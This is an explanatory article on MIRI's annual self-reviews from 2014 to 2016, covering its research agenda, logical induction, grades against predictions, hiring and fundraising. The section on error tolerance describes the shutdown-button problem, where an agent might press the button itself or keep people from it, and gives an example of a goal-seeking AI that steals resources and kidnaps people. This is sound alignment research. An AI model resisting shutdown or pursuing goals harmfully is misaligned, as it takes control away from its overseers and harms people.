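# MIRI's annual reviews of its own work, 2014 to 2017

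## What the reviews are, and the review of 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems more intelligent than people. It published a blog post reviewing its own work for each year from 2014 to 2017. In these posts, staff listed research results, hires, events and income, compared them with earlier goals, and said where MIRI had fallen short.

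Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI now says its original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that problem. In a profile for a book on effective altruism, MIRI (2014) described its founding premise as creating "Friendly AI", its early term for smarter-than-human AI with a positive impact, which fits the later aim better than the original one.

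From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly did outreach. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and trained people in rational thinking. It handed the training to a separate organisation, CFAR, and sold the conference to Singularity University in December 2012. As part of the sale it agreed to change its name, because the two "Singularity" organisations were easy to confuse, and in January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its present name. In April MIRI (2013) set out a strategy for the year that cut back outreach and moved its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a university's prestige behind them, and a precisely stated mathematical problem could interest a mathematician who did not care about AI risk. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its posting.

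Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published the review of 2014 on 22 March 2015. Malo Bourgon wrote the other three. *2015 in review* came out on 29 July 2016, *2016 in review* on 28 March 2017, and *2017 in review* on 28 November 2018, almost eleven months after the end of the year it covers.

Muehlhauser published a longer review of 2013 before these four, in five posts between December 2013 and the spring of 2014. The posts covered operations, outreach, strategic research, Friendly AI research and fundraising. In the first, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), he described the exercise as qualitative and personal, because the institute had found no numbers that tracked what it cared about and he was speaking for himself rather than for the staff. He took some of the blame for the missing numbers, since he had set no deadlines for developing them. In the post on research, MIRI's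 *2013 in Review*, he relied on his impression that the institute had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years together.

Muehlhauser explained the shorter format in a footnote to MIRI's review of 2014. He wrote that 2013 had been an unusually complicated year of shifting focus, and that the five posts had taken more effort than they were worth. A change of accounting method also let him report on the calendar year instead of March through February.

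### The six problem areas

On 23 December, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI released one of its main results of the year, a research agenda by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The paper set out six areas of open problems, and six supporting papers, one for each area, went into more detail. From the next review onwards, Bourgon graded the institute's research by these areas.

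The paper was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016 MIRI announced a new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning. The paper (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to make it accept correction when its designers have made mistakes, and how to give it good goals. Four of the six areas fall under the first question.

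**Naturalized induction** concerns how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that stands outside its environment. It receives one bit at a time, considers every computable process that might be producing the bits, gives simpler processes more weight, and predicts what comes next. A real machine is part of its environment. For example, a program that forecasts the temperature of the server room it runs in must account for the heat of its own processor. Soares and Fallenstein ask which possible worlds such an agent should consider, how it should weigh them by simplicity, and how to score the agent. They treat this together with a related problem of specifying goals. If a machine's goal is to make diamonds, defined by their atoms, it must still identify those atoms in its model of the world, which may be expressed in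 terms of quantum physics instead.

**Decision theory** is harder to program than it seems. The agent should consider each available action, work out what would happen if it took that action, and choose the best. But a deterministic program will take only one action, so "what would happen" under the others needs a definition. The agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a perfect copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. Yet the two programs must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection, and the first is better for both. A good theory would have to account for that logical link, and also handle a near-copy that makes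 the same choice only 98% of the time.

**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. For example, a box might contain a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could have the full blueprint and still not know. Researchers want to know what probabilities such a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove or refute.

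**Vingean reflection**, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. Present methods might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI that commands a whole war would need freedom to invent strategies that no verifier could list beforehand. An AI system that designs a smarter successor faces the same problem, because it cannot predict every action of an agent smarter than itself. Ideally, the system could argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this argument, because a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

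**Error tolerance** covers the second of the three questions. Its central problem is corrigibility, or how to design an agent that accepts correction. The standard toy case is a shutdown button. An agent that expects to score higher by shutting down has a reason to press the button itself, and one that expects to score lower has a reason to keep people away from it. The designer wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button but is otherwise indifferent to whether anyone does. Soares and Fallenstein mention a partial solution by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, but regard the problem as open.

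**Value specification** is the problem of giving a machine the goals its makers intend. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because its makers meant "without doing anything bad" but never wrote it down. Nobody can write down every such condition, so the agenda proposes that machines learn values from examples. But a machine shown pictures of happy people labeled "good" might conclude that people value human-shaped objects with smiles, and build those.

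Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics by four criteria. The problems had to allow progress now, be neglected by other researchers, bear on aligned systems in particular, and be unsafe to leave to an AI system. They compared their aim to Claude Shannon's in his 1950 paper on chess. Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves. No computer could complete the search, but later programmers could see from it what their shortcuts were approximating. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked that idea, had argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess.

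The third test is the most open to doubt, and the paper addresses the objection. Decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general theory of AI, and advances there could help people build powerful systems of any sort. Soares and Fallenstein granted this. They replied that people might build a powerful system using poorly understood methods but are unlikely to align one that way, so the theory helps careful builders more. This reply depends on a forecast about how AI would develop, which the results listed in the reviews could not confirm or refute.

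### The plan for 2014 and the results

The review of 2014 contains no grades, but it refers to goals that MIRI had set in June 2014. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) named three for the following six to twelve months: produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more researchers, and fundraise heavily to pay for both, with a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for the year.

Muehlhauser reported 14 technical papers and reports for 2014, up from 10 in 2013. He added that seven of the ten were unusually short reports from a single workshop in December 2013, which makes the growth in 2014 look larger than the totals suggest. Other details make it look smaller. One of the 14 is a series of blog posts by Rob Bensinger, which Muehlhauser called "semi-technical". Another, by Will Sawin and Abram Demski, is dated July 2013 in the agenda's bibliography, so he was probably counting by release date. His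 post on the research of 2013 had also listed twelve pieces for that year, including a paper on cooperation between programs and a short philosophical paper that are both missing from the later ten. Adding those two to the 2013 count and moving the Sawin and Demski paper there gives 13 for each year.

However, level totals would understate MIRI's work in 2014. The count includes only two of the agenda's six supporting papers, because MIRI did not announce the others until 2015, and the agenda itself was a far bigger piece of work than a short workshop report. The number of papers is a poor measure here, as Muehlhauser had more or less conceded a year earlier when he wrote that the institute lacked good metrics.

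The institute held one research workshop in 2014, after five in 2013. It scheduled the workshop for 3 to 11 May, on decision theory and "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their goals, and invited only people who had been to earlier workshops (MIRI, 2014). The institute cut the number deliberately, because newcomers had found it hard to contribute in 2013 and Muehlhauser wanted to give the staff researchers more time to write up results and the institute more time to recruit. Still, the plan had referred to "workshops" for veterans, in the plural, and only one took place.

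The main recruiting result was two new research fellows, Fallenstein and Soares. Both had joined in April, two months before the plan came out, so they cannot be counted as results of the plan. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI now had four full-time technical researchers instead of one, but that was the count in March 2015, when Patrick LaVictoire joined. At the end of 2014 there were three. LaVictoire was the only full-time researcher who joined between the plan and the review, and he arrived within the plan's window of six to twelve months.

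The wider pool of possible recruits grew faster. The MIRIx programme, which pays for independent groups to meet and study the institute's research problems, grew from 8 groups in July 2014 to 14 by the time of the review, and around 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. About 25 promising researchers had confirmed that they could attend an introductory workshop in the summer of 2015. Muehlhauser did not claim all the credit for this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had brought the subject into the newspapers, and other organisations had done most of the outreach. Muehlhauser's figures do not show how many of the new people would have come without MIRI's efforts.

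MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, about 73% of its stretch goal. The summer matching drive brought in roughly $400,000 of that, and the winter one $200,000. Muehlhauser admitted that the total fell "far short" of the original goal, which he called "very ambitious", but he did not repeat the goal's amount, so the percentage cannot be calculated from the review alone. The comparison is slightly loose because the goal covered March 2014 to March 2015 rather than the calendar year. When he first announced it, in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), he warned of "a substantial probability" that the institute would miss it.

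He judged himself more leniently when comparing income with the year before. He wrote that income was "slightly less" than in 2013, and only because of a single gift of about $525,000 that year from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The drop is about a fifth when measured against the cash items in the earlier review, which total about $1.57 million for March 2013 to February 2014, though the periods and the accounting differ. His main point still holds, because income rose by about 8% excluding McCaleb's gifts from both years.

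### Shortfalls, reasons and omissions

Muehlhauser admitted three shortfalls. The first was in the growth of the research programme, which he blamed mostly on a lack of staff to start new recruiting efforts. By the time he wrote, the institute had hired two contractors to fill part of the gap, one to look after the MIRIx groups and one to organise the 2015 summer workshops. The second was in the fundraising total. He explained that soon after setting the goal, the institute had decided to concentrate on recruiting instead, which he still thought was the right choice.

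The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Fundraising gave way to recruiting, but recruiting then stalled for lack of staff, whom more money might have paid for. He did not say whether the obstacle was money or the time to find suitable people. The timing is also a little odd. He had announced the goal by the beginning of April, and the June plan still contained it, with "fundraise heavily" among the three top priorities. Either he changed his mind after that, or the plan was out of date when he published it.

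The third shortfall was that the institute released the ebook of Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, his long series of essays on reasoning, in March 2015 instead of in 2014 as intended. The book was part of the recruiting effort because, according to the plan, the people who had contributed most to Friendly AI research had read these essays.

Elsewhere Muehlhauser judged that output had matched his intentions. This is only half right for strategic research, meaning work on how AI might develop and what to do about it. He wrote that the institute had cut its output as planned. It published 15 analyses, down from 23 in 2013, and 5 papers or chapters, down from 12. But it also published 54 interviews with experts, up from 16. That increase had also been a goal. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), he had promised four or more interviews a month because each took only a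 few hours of staff time. Halfway through 2014 the institute lost interest in them, citing diminishing returns, but most were already under way, so it still met the target it had given up.

The June plan also listed particular tactics, some of which disappear. MIRI (2014) described its current work on a July fundraising page, which shows how far several of the tactics had progressed by then.

| Tactic in the June plan | State in July 2014 | Account in the review of March 2015 |
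|---|---|---|
| Overview of the research agenda | Staff writing it | Published in December |
| Visits by individual researchers | Not listed | At least eight visitors |
| Book of the *Sequences* | Final editing | Late, released in March 2015 |
| Tutorials on the agenda in many cities | Staff developing and testing several | No mention |
| Collaboration with UC Berkeley | Talks continuing | No mention |
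| Cash prizes for research progress | Not listed | No mention |
| Advertisements in mathematics and computing journals | Not listed | No mention |
| Corporate sponsors | Not listed | No mention |
| Full-time Director of Development | Not listed | Still looking for development staff |

Some of these omissions matter less than others, since it would be unfair to hold MIRI to every idea in a tentative list. In the plan, MIRI said only that it "may" offer prizes and "may" advertise, and it was openly pessimistic about corporate sponsors. Muehlhauser had also warned that the tactics would probably change quickly.

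In the plan, the institute had committed to preparing the tutorials, testing them and delivering them in many cities, to help newcomers who had trouble at workshops. By July the staff were working on several. *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, an online reading guide which the institute published that year, may have taken their place, since it takes students through the topics and papers in each area of the agenda, but Muehlhauser never connected the two. A donor who read both documents would not have learned whether the tutorials had failed in testing, been replaced by the guide, or been dropped for lack of staff.

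## The review of 2015: research graded against expectations

MIRI published no plan of this kind in mid-2015. Soares took over as executive director at the start of June, when Muehlhauser left for a research job at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later assessed and funded MIRI. Soares offered donors several plans of different sizes instead of a list of tactics, and the choice between them depended on the result of a summer fundraiser.

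### Plans with a price

When the drive opened in July, MIRI (2015) named five targets. At $250,000 ("continued growth"), it could keep up its current activities, hire one to three more researchers and still have enough money for twelve months. At $500,000 ("accelerated growth"), it could expand to about ten core researchers and start some side projects. At $1.5 million, it would recruit leading mathematicians from outside the small community already interested in its work. At $3 million, it would strengthen its basic operations and run specialised conferences, and at $6 million, it would set up several research teams to try different approaches to the problem.

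Earlier summer drives had used matching, in which large donors make their gifts conditional on smaller ones. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) explained that most of the large donors were happy to give anyway, and that matching drew attention away from the projects the money would pay for. The new format also made MIRI's plans easier to check than the tactics of 2014, because each project now had a price. Deadlines were still vague. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) said that $500,000 would pay for ten researchers "over the course of the year", which could mean the calendar year or the next twelve months.

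The drive passed $250,000 at the end of July and finished at $632,011, more than $200,000 above the previous record. MIRI therefore adopted the plan for accelerated growth.

MIRI (2016) reported contributions of $1,584,109 for all of 2015, up 28% on 2014. The increase came from new donors. An anonymous donor gave $219,000 in a single gift. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was distributing research grants funded mainly by Elon Musk, gave $166,943, and a fundraising group called Raising for Effective Giving gave at least $137,023. These three sources gave about $523,000 in total, more than the overall increase of $347,000, because older donors gave less. Peter Thiel ended his support, and Jed McCaleb had given more than $100,000 in 2014.

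The total is some $280,000 higher than the one in MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), posted in January, which put the year's income at about $1.3 million. Bourgon warned readers that "small corrections" might separate his figures from earlier estimates, but this gap is too large to be a small correction, and he did not explain it. He wrote that the December fundraiser "went well", but his figure for it, $328,148, was lower than the $351,298 reported in January. Both figures are above the $150,000 that MIRI (2015) had said it needed to hold steady, and below the $450,000 that would have made it "much more confident" of sustaining its growth. MIRI was planning to spend about $1,825,000 a year, more than it had raised in 2015.

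MIRI's research team grew from three to six. Four research fellows joined: LaVictoire in March, and Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant between August and December. The net gain was three because Soares stopped being a full-time researcher when he became director.

Bourgon was pleased with this growth, but by December the team was no larger than the cheaper plan had allowed for, despite the extra money. In *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), MIRI had estimated that the first $250,000 would be enough for a team of six to eight. In *Target 3* (2015), posted on 7 August while the drive was still short of $500,000, it already expected new recruits to bring the team to six.

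A shortage of suitable people seems to have been the main obstacle, which Muehlhauser's review had left unclear. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, a public question-and-answer session in June, Soares (2015) described MIRI as "talent-constrained", though he expected money to run short again by the end of the year. The recruiting effort that began in 2014 did produce candidates. Six summer workshops and a three-week fellows programme led to job offers for two participants, Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. Garrabrant led the research that earned the year's highest grade, while Bárász postponed his start for personal reasons.

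### The grades

Bourgon organised the research part of his review by the problem areas of the 2014 agenda. He also changed what counted as a year's work by judging the new results of 2015, whether or not MIRI had published them, and listing papers by when the researchers did the work. This avoided the confusion over dates that had made Muehlhauser's paper counts hard to compare.

Bourgon also graded each area. MIRI's progress scale has five grades: 1 limited, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable. For 2015 he used only limited, modest and sizable, and he didn't define them. The judgements were Soares's. Earlier in 2016, Soares had written down how much progress he thought MIRI had made and how that compared with his expectations.

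| Area | Expected in 2015 | Grade for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited |

MIRI gave the top grade mostly because of a discovery about logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. MIRI's researchers split the problem in two.

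One is to respect known logical relations. Suppose a program is too slow to run. A reasoner who considers the claims "it outputs 3" and "it outputs 7" separately might give each a probability of 60%. But the reasoner can tell without running the program that it cannot output both, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%.

The other subproblem is to learn from patterns. Although the digits of π are fixed, someone who has looked at enough of them should come to guess that 3 and 8 occur equally often, even without a proof.

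MIRI found a separate algorithm for each subproblem and described them in two papers released in April 2016, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The two approaches seemed incompatible, so researchers could not simply combine them. Soares, commenting as So8res, later listed this incompatibility among the four 2015 results that MIRI considered its most important. It led the researchers to ask whether a single procedure could solve both subproblems, a question they answered in 2016 with logical induction.

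There are two reasons to be careful with the grade. The split took place in late 2015 and "the very beginning of 2016", so some of the credit belongs to the following year. MIRI did not mention the split when it summarised its research for donors on 1 December. Also, by the time Bourgon published the grade in July 2016, MIRI had made unannounced progress on combining the two approaches, which may have made the split look more important than it had in January.

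Naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner, received the same grade on thinner evidence. Its main result was the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device. It lets theorists model agents that reason about equally powerful agents without running into the usual paradoxes. It also needs no sharp line between agent and environment, which Bourgon saw as a sign that it was "a step in the right direction". Jan Leike then used reflective oracles to solve the old game theory problem of how players who learn about one another can start with beliefs that allow for the way the others really play.

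The results Bourgon graded as modest were also substantial mathematics. In decision theory, Critch proved that programs with limited computing power that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. Earlier work had given MIRI strong reason to expect this. Bourgon also reported a dead end. Garrabrant had conjectured that the length of a proof could help define what would happen if an agent acted differently, and Sam Eisenstat disproved both versions of the conjecture.

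In Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems. Each system trusts the next, provided that they cannot keep passing a task down the chain for ever. MIRI's researchers disagreed about what else a real system would need, and about whether anyone could do better without a full theory of logical uncertainty.

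These descriptions do not explain why a machine-checked chain of trust was rated modest and the splitting of a problem sizable. MIRI had a criterion that might have helped. Its staff wrote in *Assessing our past and potential impact*, posted in August 2015, that large-scale progress would mean finding solutions in principle to problems that nobody could yet solve even in principle, with practical algorithms to follow later. The work on logical uncertainty partly met this criterion, because it solved each half of the problem but not the whole. Bourgon did not apply the criterion to any of the areas.

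### Why corrigibility stalled

Error tolerance was the one area that fell below expectations. Researchers had tried to build better models of corrigible agents but fixed only what Bourgon called "minor defects" in their understanding.

He suggested that this might be because corrigibility was less tractable than MIRI had thought, or because it had to wait for progress in other areas, particularly logical uncertainty. The reasoning for the second explanation is that a corrigible system should treat its operators as unsure what their own preferences imply, and nobody had a good model of that kind of uncertainty.

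If the problem is intractable, further work on it may achieve little, but if it depends on logical uncertainty, the year's best result should help. Bourgon leaned towards optimism, citing the recent advances in logical uncertainty and talks at a 2016 MIRI colloquium. One of the talks covered a proposal from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley for machines that learn what people want by cooperating with them.

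A simpler explanation is that MIRI did not work on the problem very hard. Corrigibility was a "mid-level priority" in 2015, and in December MIRI wrote that three researchers had focused on error tolerance "on and off throughout the year". MIRI and Russell won a $75,000 grant to hire a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley to work on corrigibility, but they could not fill the post in time and cancelled the project, as MIRI reported in March 2017.

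Value specification had an even lower priority, and Soares's prediction of limited progress there came true. This is weak evidence of his foresight, since he also directed the institute, which had decided to spend little time on the area.

### When Soares made the predictions

Soares recorded his expectations for 2015 when he already knew the results, so comparing the two did not test his forecasts. In an August 2016 strategy post on MIRI's blog, he explained that he had written his summary of 2015, "relative to my expectations", earlier in 2016. The expectations first appeared publicly in Bourgon's review, almost seven months after the end of 2015.

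Soares wrote more cautiously in 2015 itself. In the June session, he said he would be "thrilled" by concrete progress in any one of the agenda's areas within five years. A year later, he recalled having expected modest progress in five of the six areas in 2015 alone. The two statements are compatible if "modest progress" means much less than "concrete progress", but then a grade of "modest" requires little progress.

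In the same session he called progress on the core problems "a very fuzzy metric", and said this made it important to also track more concrete numbers, such as papers and forum posts. Bourgon reported some numbers, including 139 posts by MIRI researchers and collaborators on a new research forum, but he gave no target for that figure.

Soares published his predictions for 2016 in the August post, having made them earlier that year on a date he did not give. He predicted sizable progress in logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. In the same post he announced that MIRI would soon present "a sizable new logical uncertainty result", and in that month's newsletter MIRI (2016) promised a "breakthrough". He may well have made the prediction before he knew of the result, but readers could not check, so its success is no evidence of good forecasting. His predictions for the other areas were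 a somewhat better test, because almost five months of the year remained.

He promised to publish his predictions early from 2017 onwards. Only the 2017 predictions appeared early in the year they covered, which makes them the best test of the three. MIRI graded its own results in all three years, so even the early predictions were later judged by the people who had done the work.

### The goals of mid-2015

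Bourgon opened the review's "2016 and Beyond" section by mentioning a research goal of "significant progress in five of our six focus areas", but he gave no date or period for it. The same sentence mentions operational goals that MIRI had set in July and August 2015, so the research goal could be for either 2015 or 2016. Soares's predictions don't settle which, because he expected at least modest progress in five of the six areas in both years. The exception was value specification in 2015 and Vingean reflection in 2016.

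If the goal was for 2015, MIRI missed it. Four of the six areas made modest progress or better, and only the two that shared a grade made sizable progress. If the goal was for 2016, we can't judge it by the 2015 grades.

The five operational goals are easier to follow, because Bourgon linked each one to the post where MIRI first stated it. Three came from the $500,000 plan, which donors had fully funded.

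**A core team of about ten researchers.** The team still had six members in July 2016. Bourgon explained that MIRI had put less emphasis on growth in the first half of the year to settle in its new staff. By March 2017 the team had seven members, including assistant fellows, who held junior posts lasting one or two years. Bourgon admitted growth had been slower than expected and forecast ten members within three or four months.

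MIRI wanted one or two type theorists to build tools for writing programs that reason about programs like themselves. Type theory lies between mathematics and computer science, and many programs that check proofs rely on it. In July 2016 MIRI was advertising a post while an intern did some of the work. By March 2017 it had decided to leave the post empty for at least six more months.

**Visiting scholars.** MIRI had planned to pay professors to spend a summer working with its researchers. According to Bourgon, the programme "morphed" into the 2016 colloquium, which brought in more than fifty researchers for shorter stays. The colloquium reached more people but did not provide the long collaborations the original plan was meant to provide. Bourgon did not list the goal as outstanding in March 2017.

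Non-specialist donors had asked how they could judge MIRI's research, and in August 2015 MIRI replied that it was looking into ways to get public feedback from independent researchers. In July 2016 Bourgon expected the results of an external review within a few months. The review he reported in March 2017 was by Open Philanthropy, which had designed the process itself while considering a grant and found relatively limited progress.

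In July 2016 Bourgon judged MIRI's progress toward publishing papers in elite venues "moderate (but not great)", and he did not return to the goal in the March 2017 list. He cited five papers. Conferences had already accepted two of them, on HOL and on reflective oracles, when MIRI announced the goal, and a third had appeared only at a workshop. The other two were at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which he considered more prestigious than most of MIRI's earlier venues. One was a game theory paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. The other, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, came from research in error tolerance, where MIRI had made less progress than it expected.

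## The review of 2016: logical induction, missed targets and an outside assessment

In late 2015 MIRI had split the problem of logical uncertainty into two parts. In 2016 Garrabrant found a single procedure, logical induction, that solved both, and MIRI (2017) called it "possibly our most significant technical result to date". Bourgon gave the two highest grades in the review of the year mainly for this result.

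### How logical induction works

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices on a stock market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. The reasoner sets new prices for the claims each day and must buy or sell shares at those prices.

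A theorem prover runs alongside the market and gradually settles claims. By day *n* it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The aim is to price claims accurately before the prover settles them.

The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices so far. Each must be efficient, meaning that the time it needs to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

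Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by what its holdings would be worth under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the listed theorems do not yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the theorem on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9 and, as far as the listed theorems show, could still lose all of it. On day 10 it holds ten shares, which cost $5 and are now worth $10. Its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the market fails the criterion. The market can only pass if the price rises towards $1.

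The criterion covers both of MIRI's subproblems because failing at either one gives some trader a way to profit. The first subproblem was to respect known logical relations. If the prover has shown that "the program outputs 3" and "the program outputs 7" cannot both be true, but the market prices each at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, knowing it will owe at most $1. It can repeat the trade every day without knowing anything else about the program.

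The second subproblem was to learn from patterns. For example, the market might price a series of claims that various very distant digits of π are 7s. If it keeps pricing them at 5 cents, a trader can keep buying, and about one share in ten will pay $1, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits.

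Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and the only way to prove this for a given input is to run it. For large enough *n*, a market that meets the criterion will price the claim about input *n* near $1 by day *n*, however long the proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

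They also proved that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and merges them into one large trader. On each day *n*, it searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the claims turn out, so the trader's total gain stays below $1.

Such prices exist because traders must adjust their purchases smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, the claim "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders should buy at any price below 50 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell at 50 cents or above, because it is then false. With the rule, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

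This handling of self-reference made the method useful for Vingean reflection, where trust in a smarter successor had run up against Gödel's theorem. A reasoner that only assigns probabilities can trust its later beliefs without proving its own consistency. In rough notation, Garrabrant and colleagues showed that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

For example, suppose the reasoner asks how likely a claim is, given that it will later consider the claim more than 95% likely. Its answer will be at least about 95%, even if it currently doubts the claim. It can still distrust its later self about paradoxical claims. Here the reasoner is trusting itself after more thinking, which is easier than trusting a separately designed successor.

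The best argument for the criterion is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. Some of the other five are incompatible with these twelve. For instance, an algorithm with all twelve cannot become certain of every true universal claim just by seeing more examples.

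The algorithm has severe limitations. It has an "abysmal runtime", nobody can compute in advance how long its prices will take to become accurate, and it cannot choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff's ideal learner, which has influenced practical methods even though no computer can run it.

Researchers were still drawing on the idea in 2026. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), considers programs that can read each other's code. It presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how confident one program should be about what another will do before it has a proof, though it uses the full theory only as a model. Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) borrows only the idea of limited traders, to test whether language models give consistent probabilities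 when someone rewords or negates a question. Traders betting on two or three related claims could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training a model against such traders cut the profit on negated questions about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a separate penalty for poor calibration. Two papers are too few to show how common such uses are.

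### The grades

| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Grade for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Limited | Modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Modest | Weak-to-modest |

Two of the five predictions were right, including the one for logical uncertainty, which Soares published too late to prove much.

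Progress on Vingean reflection was a pleasant surprise. MIRI had seen no major advance there since late 2012 and had planned to give the area less attention until better tools came along. Logical induction turned out to be such a tool, and it solved several outstanding problems about tiling agents. The top two grades therefore largely reflect the same discovery. Bourgon reasonably saw the overlap as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to several other puzzles about intelligence.

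Other work also counted towards the grades. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, used computational complexity theory to study logical uncertainty, defining the best feasible approximations to quantities that require too much computation to calculate exactly. In decision theory, Critch developed a way for negotiators to settle disagreements about policy even when they disagree about the facts. MIRI still had a backlog of decision theory results to write up.

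In 2016, progress fell short of MIRI's predictions in error tolerance and value specification, the two areas where it had planned to do more, and exceeded them where it had planned to cut back. For the second year in a row, MIRI had predicted modest progress in error tolerance and reported limited progress.

### The machine learning agenda and the time spent on papers

MIRI announced a second research programme in May 2016 and later released its agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, led by Jessica Taylor. Unlike the agent foundations agenda, it started from existing methods and covered ways to ensure the safety of more advanced systems descended from them, with a focus on error tolerance and value specification. MIRI planned to work on both agendas at the same time.

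The new programme produced little in its first months. MIRI held three workshops on it and in September hired Ryan Carey as an assistant research fellow to support Taylor. The two wrote about online learning, in which a system makes predictions and improves as it gets feedback, and Taylor analysed how errors might spread through a group of people who consult one another. Bourgon wrote that the work was still "very preliminary" and that it was not yet clear how tractable the new problems were, and MIRI later moved away from the agenda.

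His second reason for the low grades was that MIRI had spent less time on research than planned in the middle and later part of the year, partly because its staff were writing up results and proposals. In a public question-and-answer session in October, Soares had called this one of MIRI's main errors of 2016, and the institute planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

The admission is candid, but the writing may not have been a mistake. In August, MIRI had made writing papers a priority because it expected them to attract researchers from other fields. The papers also gave outsiders something to assess, which mattered greatly to MIRI's largest funder that year.

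### Record income and a drive that fell short

MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, 44% more than in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and Blake Borgeson, an individual donor, gave $300,000. Without these two gifts, income would have been about $1,485,000, slightly less than in 2015, though the 2015 total also included large gifts. MIRI had aimed to raise close to $2 million a year by mid-2017, and Bourgon called the result a "preliminary fulfillment" of that goal, assuming the funding lasted.

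The institute held a single drive in the autumn instead of its usual summer and winter ones. The drive raised $595,947, about 79% of its $750,000 target. MIRI hoped that donors were waiting until the end of the year to give, and they seem to have been. It received about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when it had run winter drives. The autumn drive and December together brought in about $1,026,000, compared with about $960,000 from the two drives of 2015.

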